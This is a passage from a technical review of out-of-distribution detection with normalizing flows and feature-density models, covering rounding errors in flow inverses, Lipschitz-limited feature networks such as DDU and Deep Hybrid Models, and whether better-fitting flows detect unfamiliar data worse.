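Adding a second layer to the example above can make the computed density badly wrong. The new layer subtracts 1 and multiplies by exp(20). In exact arithmetic the two layers cancel, so the input x = 20 has the log-density of a standard Gaussian at 20, about −201. In single precision, the first layer sends x = 20 to exactly 1 and the second sends it to 0, the latent centre. The two volume terms still cancel, so the computed score is −0.919, the highest the model can give. Every input between −14 and 29 gets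 this score. Over that interval alone the computed density integrates to about 17, although total probability cannot exceed 1. A detector with a likelihood threshold would accept an input 20 standard deviations from the centre.

Without the second layer, the score is fine. The input x = 0.5 lands on 1 instead of 1.000000001, and the computed log-density of −21.4 is correct to many digits, even though the inverse cannot recover x. A failed reconstruction is therefore a warning that the score may be wrong, but it does not prove it. (Both examples are again elementary calculations.)

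Xu and Campbell (2023), in *Embracing the chaos*, prove a general bound on the error that rounding causes in the log-density. The bound applies when the rounded path of an input through the layers stays within a small distance ε of the exact path of some nearby input, a property called shadowing. The error is then at most ε times a sum that measures how steeply the log-densities and volume terms change along the path. Shadowing fails in the two-layer example, because the rounded path runs from 20 to 0 while every exact path ends where it began.

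In Xu and Campbell's experiments, rounding errors grew exponentially with depth and reached the scale of the target distribution in fewer than 100 layers on two test problems, but the computed densities still looked like those from 2048-bit arithmetic. However, these flows approximated known statistical distributions and were not image models tested on unfamiliar inputs. Behrmann and colleagues report reconstruction errors for the images on which Glow failed but not the likelihoods, so it is unclear how many of the likelihoods were wrong. Recomputing them in double precision would be one way to check, since it would cut the error of 29 in the first example to about 5 × 10^−8.

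### Reconstruction error as a detection score

If unfamiliar images reconstruct badly, the reconstruction error could serve as the OOD score. Osada, Takahashi and colleagues (2022) built a detector on this idea in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Reconstruction Error and Typicality-Based Penalty*, using Glow with scales between 0.5 and 1. They argue that real images lie near a thin surface in pixel space. The density changes abruptly around this surface, which requires large local Lipschitz constants, and these magnify rounding errors. They also expect inputs far from the surface to lose precision because their latent points are so improbable.

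For their second score, they deliberately move the latent point z towards the shell of radius √d, where familiar images gather, by λ·((|z| − √d)/√d)² before running the flow backwards. For CIFAR-10, √d is 55.4 and they set λ to 50. A point at distance 63.9, the median for one of their sets of altered images, moves by about 1.2, while a point one standard deviation from the usual distance moves by only 0.008. This penalized score combines a point's distance from the shell with how strongly the inverse stretches space around it.

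The table gives the AUROC in percent. The averages cover all the test sets, including four adversarial ones for each model. Adversarial images are photographs with small alterations designed to fool a classifier.

| Trained on | Tested against | Latent distance alone | Reconstruction error | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 84.9 | 92.5 | 93.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet | 84.2 | 94.2 | 95.7 |
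| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial images (weakest CW attack) | 51.1 | 96.1 | 95.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Average of 11 sets | 79.5 | 94.9 | 96.3 |
| Tiny ImageNet | CelebA | 97.5 | 46.7 | 95.6 |
| Tiny ImageNet | LSUN bedrooms | 98.8 | 62.0 | 99.0 |
| Tiny ImageNet | Adversarial images (weakest CW attack) | 51.9 | 92.4 | 92.4 |
| Tiny ImageNet | Average of 10 sets | 88.7 | 79.9 | 97.4 |

Each part of the score detects unfamiliar inputs that the other misses. With Tiny ImageNet as the training set, reconstruction error was close to chance on ordinary photographs, and latent distance accounted for nearly all of the detection. The reverse was true on the adversarial images. On photographs of 224 by 224 pixels, reconstruction error alone averaged above 95 and the penalty added little.

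One weakness of these results is that Osada and colleagues chose λ from its results on CelebA and one adversarial set, both of which are also test sets. The choice made a large difference for the Tiny ImageNet model against CelebA, where the AUROC was 46.7 with λ = 0, 80.0 with λ = 10 and 95.6 with λ = 100. Another weakness is that they did not test on SVHN, where neither reconstruction error nor latent distance looks promising. Behrmann and colleagues' Glow reconstructed SVHN images at least as well as CIFAR-10 images, and in Osada's later study of image complexity, latent distance was no better than guessing on this pair.

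House numbers may reconstruct well for the same reason that they get high likelihoods. The forward map stretches space more around them, as their high volume terms show, so on average the inverse shrinks errors there. At each image, Kamkari and colleagues count the directions that the inverse does not shrink almost to nothing, which estimates how many dimensions the model's data occupy nearby. They flag an image if either its likelihood or this count is low. On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, this raised the AUROC from 6.3 to 93.6, although the 93.6 assumes the best pair of thresholds for each false-alarm rate.

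Detecting unfamiliar inputs by reconstruction error also requires the flow to be somewhat unstable. Residual Flow reconstructed random noise more accurately than CIFAR-10 images, so a detector using its reconstruction error would rank noise as more familiar than photographs. As a flow's likelihood becomes more numerically reliable, its rounding errors become less useful for detecting unfamiliar inputs.

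### What a bound repairs

A Lipschitz bound limits rounding errors, and a bound on the scales does so to a lesser extent. The computed score is then close to the model's actual density, and scores for noise or textures are finite and can be compared with other scores. The bounds don't change which images have high density. Constant-volume Glow has shift-only coupling layers and Residual Flow has a Lipschitz bound, yet both assign higher likelihoods to SVHN than to CIFAR-10.

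Kamkari and colleagues tested invertibility more directly. Their Glow models generated images with visible defects, which they attributed to the affine layers, so they switched to a flow whose coupling layers apply a smooth increasing curve to each value. They passed a batch of SVHN images forward and back through such a flow trained on CelebA, and it reconstructed the images intact. The likelihood still gave an AUROC of only 14.6% on that pair. They also computed the likelihoods of diffusion models more accurately, using more solver steps and more random samples. This did not change how the likelihoods ranked familiar and unfamiliar data, and on FashionMNIST against MNIST, detection became worse with more steps.

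Exploding inverses remain possible in current flows. *Normalizing Flow Maps* (2026) describes TARFlow, a transformer-based model, as the state of the art among flows in image quality and scalability. Each layer multiplies by exp(−α), where a transformer computes α from earlier parts of the image, and the inverse multiplies by exp(α). A large α can therefore magnify rounding errors, just as a very negative s does in a coupling layer. Behrmann and colleagues did not analyse autoregressive flows like TARFlow, so their tests do not show how such a model would behave on unfamiliar images.

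## Density models on features from a Lipschitz-limited network

A flow trained on pixels gets most of its likelihood from fine detail, and neither a Lipschitz bound nor more accurate arithmetic changes that. Some researchers therefore apply the density model to features that a neural network computes from each image, usually the values just before its final classification layer. They apply the Lipschitz limit to this network to keep it from giving unfamiliar images features close to those of familiar ones.

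### Flows on features without a limit

Kirichenko and colleagues used features from a network with no Lipschitz limit. They extracted 1,792 features per image with EfficientNet, a classifier trained on ImageNet photographs, and trained a separate RealNVP on each dataset's features. The table compares the AUROC (in percent) of these models with that of their RealNVPs trained on pixels.

| Trained on | Tested against | Pixels | Features |
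|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 6.0 | 73.31 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 56.0 | 99.99 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 6.3 | 99.99 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 67.7 | 99.99 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 98.4 | 99.98 |

The features have more than half as many dimensions as the images, so lower dimension alone cannot explain the improvement. Density rankings depend on the representation of the data, and this one changes them in a way that improves out-of-distribution detection.

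A Lipschitz limit helps only if it improves on this. CIFAR-10 against SVHN has the most room for improvement. The ranking is no longer inverted, but the two sets of likelihoods still overlap heavily. One would expect this overlap if EfficientNet gave some house numbers nearly the same features as CIFAR-10 photographs.

### Feature collapse

A classifier needs only the information that separates its classes, and training can lead it to discard the rest. Suppose each input has two values, x1 and x2, and the classes differ only in x1, so the network learns the feature f(x1, x2) = x1. In the training data, x2 is always close to 0. The input (1, 50) is therefore very unusual, but it has the same feature as the familiar input (1, 0). Researchers call this overlap feature collapse, and no density model on that feature can tell the two inputs apart.

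Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, write the remedy as a bi-Lipschitz condition on the network f:

K_L · |a − b| ≤ |f(a) − f(b)| ≤ K_U · |a − b|.

With a lower Lipschitz bound of K_L = 0.1, the features of (1, 50) and (1, 0) must be at least 5 apart. The lower bound prevents collapse, while the upper bound keeps the features smooth, which helps the network generalize (*On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, 2021).

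As in invertible residual flows, a block x + g(x) meets both bounds when spectral normalization keeps the Lipschitz constant α of g below one. The distance between any two outputs is then at least 1 − α times the distance between their inputs. The residual connection is essential because spectral normalization alone sets only an upper bound, which a layer that maps every input to zero also satisfies.

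The lower bound weakens quickly with depth, and ten blocks with α = 0.5 can already shrink a distance about a thousandfold.

### Where the guarantee runs out

Image classifiers tend to lose accuracy when the limit is below one, so researchers raise it. *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) sets it to 3 in the networks that have a limit. *Deep Hybrid Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Cao and Zhang, 2022) sets it to 6 for images. At these values the lower bound 1 − α is negative, so it provides no guarantee.

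Cao and Zhang defend the loose limit by arguing that the usual one-step estimate greatly overstates the spectral norm of a convolution. For a limit of 6 to keep the true norm below one, the estimate would have to be more than six times the true value.

A second gap is that these networks have fewer features than inputs. Even a linear map from 3,072 pixel values to 1,792 features sends at least 1,280 independent directions to zero. Cao and Zhang answer that images lie on a curved surface of much lower dimension, where a map can preserve distances. But this argument covers only inputs on the surface, and unfamiliar images may lie off it.

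Smith and colleagues prove a more modest result in *Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?* (2021). Under mild assumptions, residual networks approximately preserve distances in the low-frequency part of an image, which is what remains after blurring away fine detail. On natural images, this seemed to hold even with a Lipschitz limit above one, which their proof does not cover. Two images that differ only in fine detail could still be mapped to the same features.

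Preserving pixel distances is not always desirable either. Postels, Segu and colleagues (2021) note in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* that spectral normalization ties the features to Euclidean distance, and that a suitable distance is hard to choose for high-dimensional data. Cao and Zhang argue that unfamiliar images can lie closer to the centre of the training data than familiar ones, and that a very strict limit would reduce a residual network to nearly the identity map, making detection impossible. A useful network has to discard most pixel detail while keeping whatever marks an image as unfamiliar, and a limit on distances doesn't distinguish between the two.

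### SNGP and Deep Deterministic Uncertainty

Liu and colleagues introduced SNGP (spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process), a classifier rather than a density model, in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020). SNGP applies spectral normalization to the hidden layers after every training step and replaces the final layer with an approximate Gaussian process, whose predictions become less certain far from the training data. A follow-up, *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022), argues that a model's uncertainty should depend on an input's distance from the training data as well as its distance from the boundary between classes.

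Mukhoti and colleagues investigated whether a special output layer is necessary. Their method, Deep Deterministic Uncertainty (DDU), trains an ordinary residual classifier with spectral normalization and then fits one Gaussian to the features of each class. DDU scores a new image by its density under the mixture of these Gaussians. It separately uses the classifier's softmax probabilities to flag ambiguous images of familiar kinds.

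The table gives their results, averaged over 25 runs, for a Wide ResNet, a large residual classifier, trained on CIFAR-10. DUQ is an earlier method that scores an image by its distance from the centre of each class and limits the network with a penalty on its gradients. The last three columns are AUROCs.

| Method | Limit on the network | Accuracy | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
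| Softmax entropy | None | 95.98 | 94.44 | 89.39 | 88.42 |
| DUQ | Gradient penalty | 94.60 | 93.71 | 85.92 | 86.83 |
| SNGP | Spectral normalization | 96.04 | 94.0 | 91.13 | 89.97 |
| DDU | Spectral normalization | 95.97 | 97.86 | 91.34 | 91.07 |
| Ensemble of five networks | None | 96.59 | 97.73 | 92.13 | 90.06 |

DDU matches the ensemble with a fraction of the computation. But SNGP applies the same kind of Lipschitz limit and does no better on SVHN than a classifier without one, so the limit alone does not guarantee better detection. The softmax and DDU rows differ in both the network and the score, so they don't show how much each contributes.

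Mukhoti and colleagues offer two pieces of evidence that the limit matters. An earlier detector also fitted Gaussians to the features of a residual classifier, but without a limit. To do well, it needed altered inputs, densities from several layers and tuning on unfamiliar data, none of which DDU needs. They also trained networks on MNIST digits, including ambiguous ones, and tested them on FashionMNIST. A residual network with spectral normalization gave the clothing images much lower feature densities than the digits, while the densities overlapped in two older designs, LeNet and VGG-16. Those designs also lack residual connections, so this comparison again doesn't isolate the effect of the limit.

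### Deep Hybrid Models

Cao and Zhang put a normalizing flow on the features of a spectrally normalized classifier and train both together. The objective adds the flow's log-likelihood, multiplied by a small weight λ, to the usual classification objective. At test time, they use the flow's likelihood as the out-of-distribution score.

Cao and Zhang leave out the network's volume term, which takes a lot of computation when the dimension changes. They argue that a bi-Lipschitz network nearly preserves volume, so the density of an image x is close to that of its features h, p(x) ≈ p(h). They expect volumes to change by a factor of about 1.14 for ten blocks with α = 0.1 and data on a three-dimensional surface.

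The 1.14 is an expected value. The paper's worst-case bound for the same network allows a factor of about 24, and in 100 dimensions the formula for the expected value gives about 93 (both calculated from the paper's formulas). Neither formula applies when the limit is 6.

Their experiments include the most complete ablation in this literature. The table shows the mean AUROC (%) over ten runs for each combination. CLINC150 is a set of requests to a text assistant, and its unfamiliar inputs are requests outside the assistant's scope.

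| Model | CIFAR-10 against SVHN | CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 | CLINC150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 92.3 | 86.8 | 80.6 | 97.5 |
| With spectral normalization | 95.6 | 87.2 | 81.1 | 97.6 |
| With flow | 99.8 | 95.1 | 94.5 | 99.1 |
| With both | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Most of the gain comes from the flow. Spectral normalization alone adds at most 3.3 points, and about half a point on the harder pairs. Combined with the flow, it adds about 5 points on those pairs. Cao and Zhang say that it mainly makes training reliable. Without spectral normalization, some runs reached 100 and others fell below 90.

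Baselines also vary between papers. Cao and Zhang found that SNGP scored 5.5 points higher than an ordinary classifier at separating CIFAR-10 from SVHN, while Mukhoti and colleagues, using the same type of network, found that it scored 0.4 points lower. A gain of a few points from a Lipschitz limit is therefore within the range of differences between laboratories.

### An attempt to reproduce the result

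Cao and Zhang did not release their code. In the master's thesis *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Hybrid Models*, Schlumbom (2024) rebuilt the model with a Wide ResNet and a Residual Flow and searched extensively for good settings. The table compares the rebuilt model's AUROC with that of the same network's softmax output, a baseline that needs no density model. In the last row, the familiar images show four species of stink bug found in New Zealand, and the unfamiliar ones show two potential pests.

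| Trained on | Tested against | Softmax | Rebuilt hybrid | Cao and Zhang |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 94.7 | 97.4 | 100 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 86.4 | 90.6 | 100 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 80.1 | 62.3 | 100 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 83.3 | 70.7 | 100 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 93.2 | 93.3 | not reported |
| Stink bugs | Other stink bugs | 76.0 | 60.3 | not reported |

On CIFAR-10 the rebuilt model performs about as well as DDU, which uses one Gaussian per class instead of a flow. On CIFAR-100 and the stink bugs it performs much worse than the softmax baseline. Schlumbom also found that the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 test sets share a photograph of a van, labelled as a car in one and a bus in the other. Identical images get identical scores, so the two sets cannot be separated perfectly, although one shared photograph would not visibly lower a rounded AUROC.

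The thesis traces much of the difficulty to joint training. When a flow models pixels, the data are fixed. Here the classifier can raise the flow's likelihood by squeezing all the features together. Shrinking 100 features tenfold, for example, adds 100 · log 10 ≈ 230 nats to the log-density without modelling anything better, whereas guessing among ten classes costs only 2.3 nats. With a weight λ of 0.01, the two would balance. (This is an elementary calculation, not one from the thesis.)

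Schlumbom saw a sudden change of this kind in short training runs, where raising λ from 0.00359 to 0.00367 lowered the AUROC against SVHN from 94.6 to 54.9. At λ = 0.06, the value Cao and Zhang report for images, detection was no better than guessing. The final CIFAR-10 model needed a λ 160 times smaller. Detection also failed completely unless the model rescaled the features before passing them to the flow.

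Spectral normalization did not prevent this squeezing. The features were more concentrated with a limit of 0.95 than with a limit of 3 (standard deviations of 0.042 and 0.204), and both accuracy and detection were worse. Loosening the limit beyond 4 changed little, and the flow's average log-determinant ended about the same as with no limit. Without spectral normalization, Schlumbom also saw none of the instability that Cao and Zhang describe. If a limit of 6 barely affects the network, it is unclear why it should have raised Cao and Zhang's AUROC from 95 to 100.

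Another test checked whether p(x) ≈ p(h) holds. On a two-dimensional dataset of two interlocking crescents, the network keeps two dimensions, so one can add up the probability the model assigns to the whole input space. The total should be 1, but it was about 0.4. A limit of 0.2 raised it to 0.995 but reduced accuracy.

Deep Residual Flow (Zisselman and Tamar, 2020) is an out-of-distribution detector that adds a learned correction to a Gaussian model of a classifier's features. Despite its name, it does not use Lipschitz-limited residual blocks, so its results are not evidence about the effect of limiting the Lipschitz constant.

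### Calibration and Density-Softmax

Postels and colleagues compared DUQ, SNGP and DDU with ensembles and with another method that averages several predictions. They confirmed that the single-network methods detect unfamiliar data well and scale up to labelling every pixel of a street scene. Their main criticism was that calibration, meaning how well a model's uncertainty tracks its actual errors, was poor under gradual changes to the images, such as increasing corruption. They also varied the strength of the Lipschitz limits and found that, for some of the limiting techniques, it correlated only weakly with detection and calibration. This weakens the claim that the detectors work because of the limit.

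Bui and Liu (2024), in *Density-Softmax*, address the calibration problem directly, in three training steps.

1. They train a classifier with a penalty that pushes the largest stretching factor of the feature network towards 1 at each training image.
2. They freeze the feature network, fit a normalizing flow to its features and rescale the density to between 0 and 1.
3. They retrain the final layer with its outputs multiplied by the density.

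An image with a low feature density then gets nearly equal probabilities for all classes. For example, if the outputs for three classes are 4, 0 and 0, the first class gets a probability of 96% at a density of 1, 43% at a density of 0.1 and 33% at a density of 0. Freezing the features also removes the incentive to squeeze them together that Schlumbom found in joint training.

However, the penalty does not rule out feature collapse, because it constrains only the direction that the network stretches most. The feature f(x1, x2) = x1 from the earlier example ignores x2 but incurs no penalty, since its largest stretching factor is exactly 1. Bui and Liu prove that their model's predictions become uniform as an input's features move far from the training features, but this does not help with unfamiliar inputs whose features stay close.

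The table gives some of the results. The calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, measured here on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. AUPR, the area under the precision–recall curve, is a detection measure related to the AUROC, but it also depends on the ratio of familiar to unfamiliar images. The AUPR columns are for models trained on CIFAR-100.

| Method | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Calibration error | AUPR, SVHN | AUPR, CIFAR-10 |
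|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 96.0 | 0.153 | 88.2 | 74.5 |
| DDU | 96.0 | 0.153 | 89.0 | 79.7 |
| SNGP | 96.0 | 0.078 | 92.3 | 80.1 |
| Ensemble | 96.6 | 0.087 | 88.8 | 78.0 |
| Density-Softmax | 96.0 | 0.060 | 91.0 | 80.4 |

Density-Softmax has the lowest calibration error, which is a partial answer to Postels and colleagues. Its detection scores are about the same as SNGP's. The DDU row omits the method's optional recalibration step, so DDU's class probabilities there are no better calibrated than an ordinary classifier's.

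Bui and Liu also removed each part of their method in turn. Without the gradient penalty, accuracy on strongly blurred CIFAR-10 images fell from 91.2% to 78.6%. Without the density, the calibration error on ordinary CIFAR-10 rose from 0.01 to 0.03. These tests support using the penalty to make a classifier more robust to corruption, but they do not measure its effect on detecting unfamiliar data.

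### The cost in accuracy

In the published comparisons, spectral normalization causes almost no loss of accuracy. DDU's accuracy is within 0.01 points of the ordinary classifier's on CIFAR-10 and slightly higher on CIFAR-100 (80.98% compared with 80.26%). Cao and Zhang also report small gains. DUQ, which uses a gradient penalty, loses 1.4 points on CIFAR-10, though its output layer also differs.

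The Lipschitz limit does not reduce accuracy, largely because of how researchers choose it. Liu and colleagues recommend trying 0.95, 1, 2 and so on, and keeping the smallest value that preserves accuracy. Cao and Zhang follow this procedure. For a Wide ResNet, it gives a limit of 6, which is too loose for the guarantee.

Schlumbom found that tighter limits can reduce accuracy. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell rapidly at limits below 2. On the two crescents, the limit of 0.2 that restored the total probability lowered accuracy from 100% to 91%. On five concentric rings, each a separate class, lowering the limit from 0.9 to 0.1 reduced accuracy from 94% to 20%, the same as guessing.

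Text is an exception. Cao and Zhang used a limit of 0.95 for XLNet, a language model, and accuracy on CLINC150 stayed at 97.1% when they added spectral normalization without a flow. Of these experiments on real data, this one comes closest to the conditions of the theory, but the change raised the AUROC by only 0.1 points.

### Other ways to avoid collapse

A Lipschitz limit is one of several ways to keep information in the features. Postels and colleagues describe methods that add a second network to reconstruct the image from its features, so that discarding information worsens the reconstruction. Other methods use contrastive learning, which trains a network to tell individual images apart. Invertible networks cannot discard information before the final classification layer, but their likelihoods on pixels have the problems described in earlier sections.

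*Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks* takes the features from an intermediate layer instead. It projects and normalizes them, reduces their dimension further, and, like DDU, fits one Gaussian per class. These features have passed through fewer layers that could discard information, so the method may not need the whole network to preserve distances.

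Large pretrained networks might also make the Lipschitz limit less necessary. Mukhoti and colleagues suggest that contrastive training on very large datasets could produce suitable features without it, and EfficientNet, pretrained on ImageNet, separated most pairs with no limit. Bui and Liu leave uncertainty estimates for large pretrained models to future work. The older methods DDU and DUQ are still available in *probly* (2026), a software library for uncertainty estimation, whose documentation describes DDU's feature map as only approximately bi-Lipschitz.

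## Whether models that fit better detect worse

Several of the restricted flows detected unfamiliar images better than ordinary flows did, and some fitted in-distribution data worse. Kirichenko and colleagues argue more generally that the properties that let flows generate high-fidelity images can harm detection. If so, models with better bits per dimension should tend to have worse AUROCs. Studies that left the architecture unrestricted can test this, and also show whether flows lack the capacity to tell datasets apart.

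### Training a flow to reject a named dataset

When Kirichenko and colleagues trained RealNVP to accept a target dataset and reject a second, named one, the network maximized

(average log p(x) over the target images) − (average log p(x) over those images of the second dataset with log p(x) > c).

Without the floor c, the network could increase this quantity without limit by pushing the second dataset's log-likelihood towards minus infinity, regardless of its fit to the target. With the floor, an image stops counting once its log-likelihood drops below c. For colour images, c was −100,000, whereas a photograph scored at 3.464 bits per dimension has a log-likelihood of about −7,400 in natural-log units.

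They trained on three pairs of datasets, each in both directions: CIFAR-10 with SVHN, CIFAR-10 with CelebA, and FashionMNIST with MNIST. The models clearly separated the two datasets in every pair. They used the same network and training settings as the ordinary runs that failed, so those runs did not fail for lack of capacity.

A model trained to reject SVHN gave CelebA about the same likelihood as CIFAR-10, and a model trained to reject CelebA did the same for SVHN. Kirichenko and colleagues contrast this with an earlier experiment, in which a PixelCNN trained to reject the very broad Tiny Images collection consistently gave CIFAR-10 a higher likelihood than every other benchmark dataset. The range of images in the rejected dataset may therefore matter, although the two experiments also used different kinds of model.

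### Fit and detection in the same run

Testing the trade-off requires both bits per dimension and an AUROC from the same trained model, but detection papers often give only the AUROC. The table lists three pairs of runs from earlier sections that have both. The PixelCNN++ scores are converted from log-likelihoods, assuming natural-log units.

| Trained on, tested against | Model | Bits per dimension | AUROC | Score used |
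|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST, MNIST | Glow, convolutional | 2.9 | 15 | Likelihood |
| FashionMNIST, MNIST | Glow, fully connected | 4.8 | 81 | Likelihood |
| FashionMNIST, MNIST | PixelCNN++, ordinary training | 2.85 | 9.7 | Likelihood |
| FashionMNIST, MNIST | PixelCNN++, trained to reject MNIST | 2.87 | 100 | Likelihood |
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | Variational diffusion model | 2.49 | 53 | Probably two-sided |
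| CIFAR-10, SVHN | Wavelet cascade of diffusion models | 2.35 | 74 | Two-sided |

These comparisons are too few to show a trend, and they point in different directions. The Glow model that fitted worse detected better. The two PixelCNN++ models fitted almost equally well but had AUROCs at opposite ends of the scale, though one of them had seen the unfamiliar data in training. Among the diffusion models, better fit went with better detection, but the detection score was not plain likelihood.

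Glow and Residual Flow can be compared more loosely, since Kim and Yoon retrained both on the same ten dataset pairs. Residual Flow has the better published score on CIFAR-10 (3.28, versus 3.464 for Glow in the original study). It did worse than Glow wherever SVHN was the unfamiliar data, with an AUROC of 1.6 versus 12.9 for models trained on CelebA. It did better on CIFAR-10 against CelebA (63.5 versus 51.4) and on FashionMNIST against MNIST. These results are mixed, and the published scores come from other runs, so the comparison is weak evidence about how fit relates to detection.

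Theory gives one firm result, and it goes against the trade-off. No model's average score on a source can be lower than that source's entropy in bits per dimension. If a model scores 3.464 on its own photographs, any unfamiliar source with an entropy above 3.464 must get a lower likelihood on average, whatever the architecture. A model that scores 2.35 extends this guarantee to every source with an entropy above 2.35. Better fit therefore helps with unfamiliar data that are hard to predict. It gives no such guarantee for house numbers, because the Glow trained on SVHN scored 2.057, so their entropy can be no higher than that. (This is an elementary consequence of the definitions and does not come from a paper.)

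### Continuous flows on speech

Cao and colleagues tested a more modern model, F5-TTS, a transformer-based continuous flow that generates speech. Its developers trained it on about 100,000 hours of speech by flow matching, which trains the network to follow straight lines between noise and data samples. In a continuous flow, the volume term is an integral along the path of how strongly the flow expands or compresses space.

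The unfamiliar data were mispronounced sounds in recordings of 78 American children reading aloud. Cao and colleagues cut each recording into individual sounds. To estimate the likelihood of each sound given everything around it, they ran the whole recording backwards to noise and counted only the expansion and compression in that sound's coordinates. They also tried scores that measure how far the path to noise departs from a straight line, without using likelihood. The table gives the AUROC (%) for separating correct from incorrect sounds, for each score alone and for a relative version that compares the score under two conditions.

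| Score | Alone | Relative |
|---|---|---|
| Latent term | 54.5 | 59.6 |
| Distance from the usual latent radius | 57.8 | 39.1 |
| Likelihood | 64.1 | 66.8 |
| Straight-line distance divided by path length | 52.5 | 70.1 |
| Agreement of the path with the straight direction | 51.6 | 73.8 |

Their evidence for inversion is one example, the vowel in "cat", where the mispronounced version got a higher likelihood than the correct one. Over the whole dataset, likelihood detected mispronunciations only weakly, but it ranked the sounds correctly more often than not. The volume term helped, since likelihood did better than the latent term alone. In Glow on CIFAR-10, by contrast, the volume term caused the inversion.

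Unlike the image tests, this task also requires the model to judge whether a sound fits its context, because a mispronounced vowel is usually an ordinary speech sound in the wrong word. A detector based on speech recognition, which is trained to make that distinction, reached 91.5. The study therefore shows that a large continuous flow can give unhelpful likelihoods, but it does not show the systematic reversal seen with CIFAR-10 and SVHN.

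### Why inversion is rare in tables

Kim and colleagues found few failures on 47 tabular datasets, partly because of how they define a failure. Most competing detectors must have a higher AUROC than the flow, and the smallest lead among those detectors must exceed a threshold. A single competitor that is barely ahead therefore prevents a failure from counting. Kim and colleagues mostly set the threshold at 30 points or more, although no competitor led the flow by more than 16.6 points on any dataset.

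The plain AUROCs support the same conclusion and don't depend on that definition. The flow's AUROC fell below 50 on only one dataset, yeast, where it was 46.5. Eight of the 13 competitors also scored below 50 there, which suggests that the dataset is hard for every method. Kirichenko and colleagues had earlier tested RealNVP on two particle-physics tables with 15 and 50 features, training on one class and treating the other as unfamiliar, and got AUROCs from 71 to 88.

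The flow in these tests was the constant-volume NICE, which beat the more expressive RealNVP on every overall measure. It also beat MAF, another flexible flow, on five of the seven datasets where MAF trained stably. This is the most direct support for the idea that less expressive flows detect better. However, a more flexible network may not fit a small tabular dataset better, so the comparison is more about architecture than fit.

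Kim and colleagues tested whether low dimension protects tabular data from inversion by reducing images to a set number of roughly independent components and training a RealNVP with fully connected networks on those components. The table gives the AUROC in percent.

| Trained on | Tested against | 1,024 components | 512 | 256 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 23.1 | 29.2 | 29.8 | 31.4 |
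| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 8.4 | 11.6 | 20.4 | 34.9 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 12.1 | 17.8 | 27.5 | 47.1 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 99.2 | 98.4 | 94.9 | 85.2 |
| SVHN | CelebA | 99.8 | 98.1 | 97.2 | 94.8 |

With fewer components, the inverted pairs became less inverted, and detection got worse on the correctly ranked pairs. This fits the theory, in which small differences in entropy per feature add up over many features. But discarding components also discards information, which would push any detector towards 50. Even with 30 components, which is fewer than the number of features in many tables, every inverted pair stayed below 50.

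Their other explanation is that table columns are less correlated than neighbouring pixels. They measured this by estimating how many dimensions the data really occupy. CIFAR-10 images occupy about 11 of their 3,072 dimensions, or 0.4%, while four example tables occupy between 39% and 81%. Features from a pretrained network do not fit this explanation well. CIFAR-10 features occupy about 23 of 512 dimensions, or 4.5%, which is much closer to images than to tables. Yet the flow beat all the competing deep detectors on nine of ten sets of image and text features, so strong correlation alone does not seem to produce inversion.

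Detection can also get worse in high dimension when the two sources have equal entropy. In a simulation, Kim and colleagues tested how well flows separate two Gaussians with the same entropy and different means. With common activation functions, the AUROC of NICE and RealNVP fell towards 50 as the dimension grew. The drop also depended on the activation function, so they do not attribute it to dimension alone.

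### A flow checked against the true density

The true density of images is unknown, so a bad ranking could come from a poorly fitted model or from a score that would fail even with a perfect model. *A Step Towards Understanding Normalizing Flows and their Likelihood Behavior* (de Bruin, 2024), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, separates these two explanations by using data whose density is known. The training data came from correlated Gaussians in 10, 20, 50 or 100 dimensions. The model was a plain affine coupling flow, without convolutions, multiple scales or Glow's channel mixing.

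On new data from the training source, the flow's average log-likelihood was almost the same as the true one. The thesis then evaluated it on nearly 300 other distributions of three kinds:

- the training Gaussian, shrunk or stretched by a factor s and shifted by an amount t;
- the same variants with a little added noise and a slightly moved mean;
- Gaussians with entirely different correlations and means, meant as clear outliers.

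When the data were only shrunk or stretched, the flow's error stayed about as small as on the training source. But in 20 dimensions, a shift of 0.25 was enough for the flow to greatly overestimate the density. When the shifted data were also shrunk to 0.75, the flow gave them the same range of likelihoods as the training data. Shrinking raises the likelihood and shifting should lower it by more, but the flow underestimated the effect of the shift.

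The thesis detected outliers with a two-sided rule that flags any input whose log-likelihood lies outside a range containing 97.5% of the familiar data. In 50 dimensions, this rule with the true density caught 98% of the clear outliers on average and never less than 96%. Detection with the flow's density was poor, because the outliers' likelihoods largely overlapped with those of the training data. In 100 dimensions, the outliers even had slightly higher likelihoods than the training data. On the slightly perturbed data (with no shrinking or further shift), the true density flagged 38% and the flow flagged 2%, which is roughly the rate at which the rule flags familiar data by mistake.

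The same rule worked with the true density but failed with the flow's estimate, so the flow's estimates were wrong away from the training data, even though it fit familiar data well. This supports Zhang and colleagues' view that inversion comes from estimation error, at least for data like these. It doesn't settle the question for images, because the thesis chose outliers with low true density, and the true density of a house-number image under the distribution that CIFAR-10 was drawn from is unknown.

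de Bruin suspects that the coupling layers pass information to each other, as Kirichenko and colleagues found on images. The thesis tested only coupling flows, so it cannot isolate that cause. It does show that a flow can overrate unfamiliar data without convolutions or neighbouring pixels.

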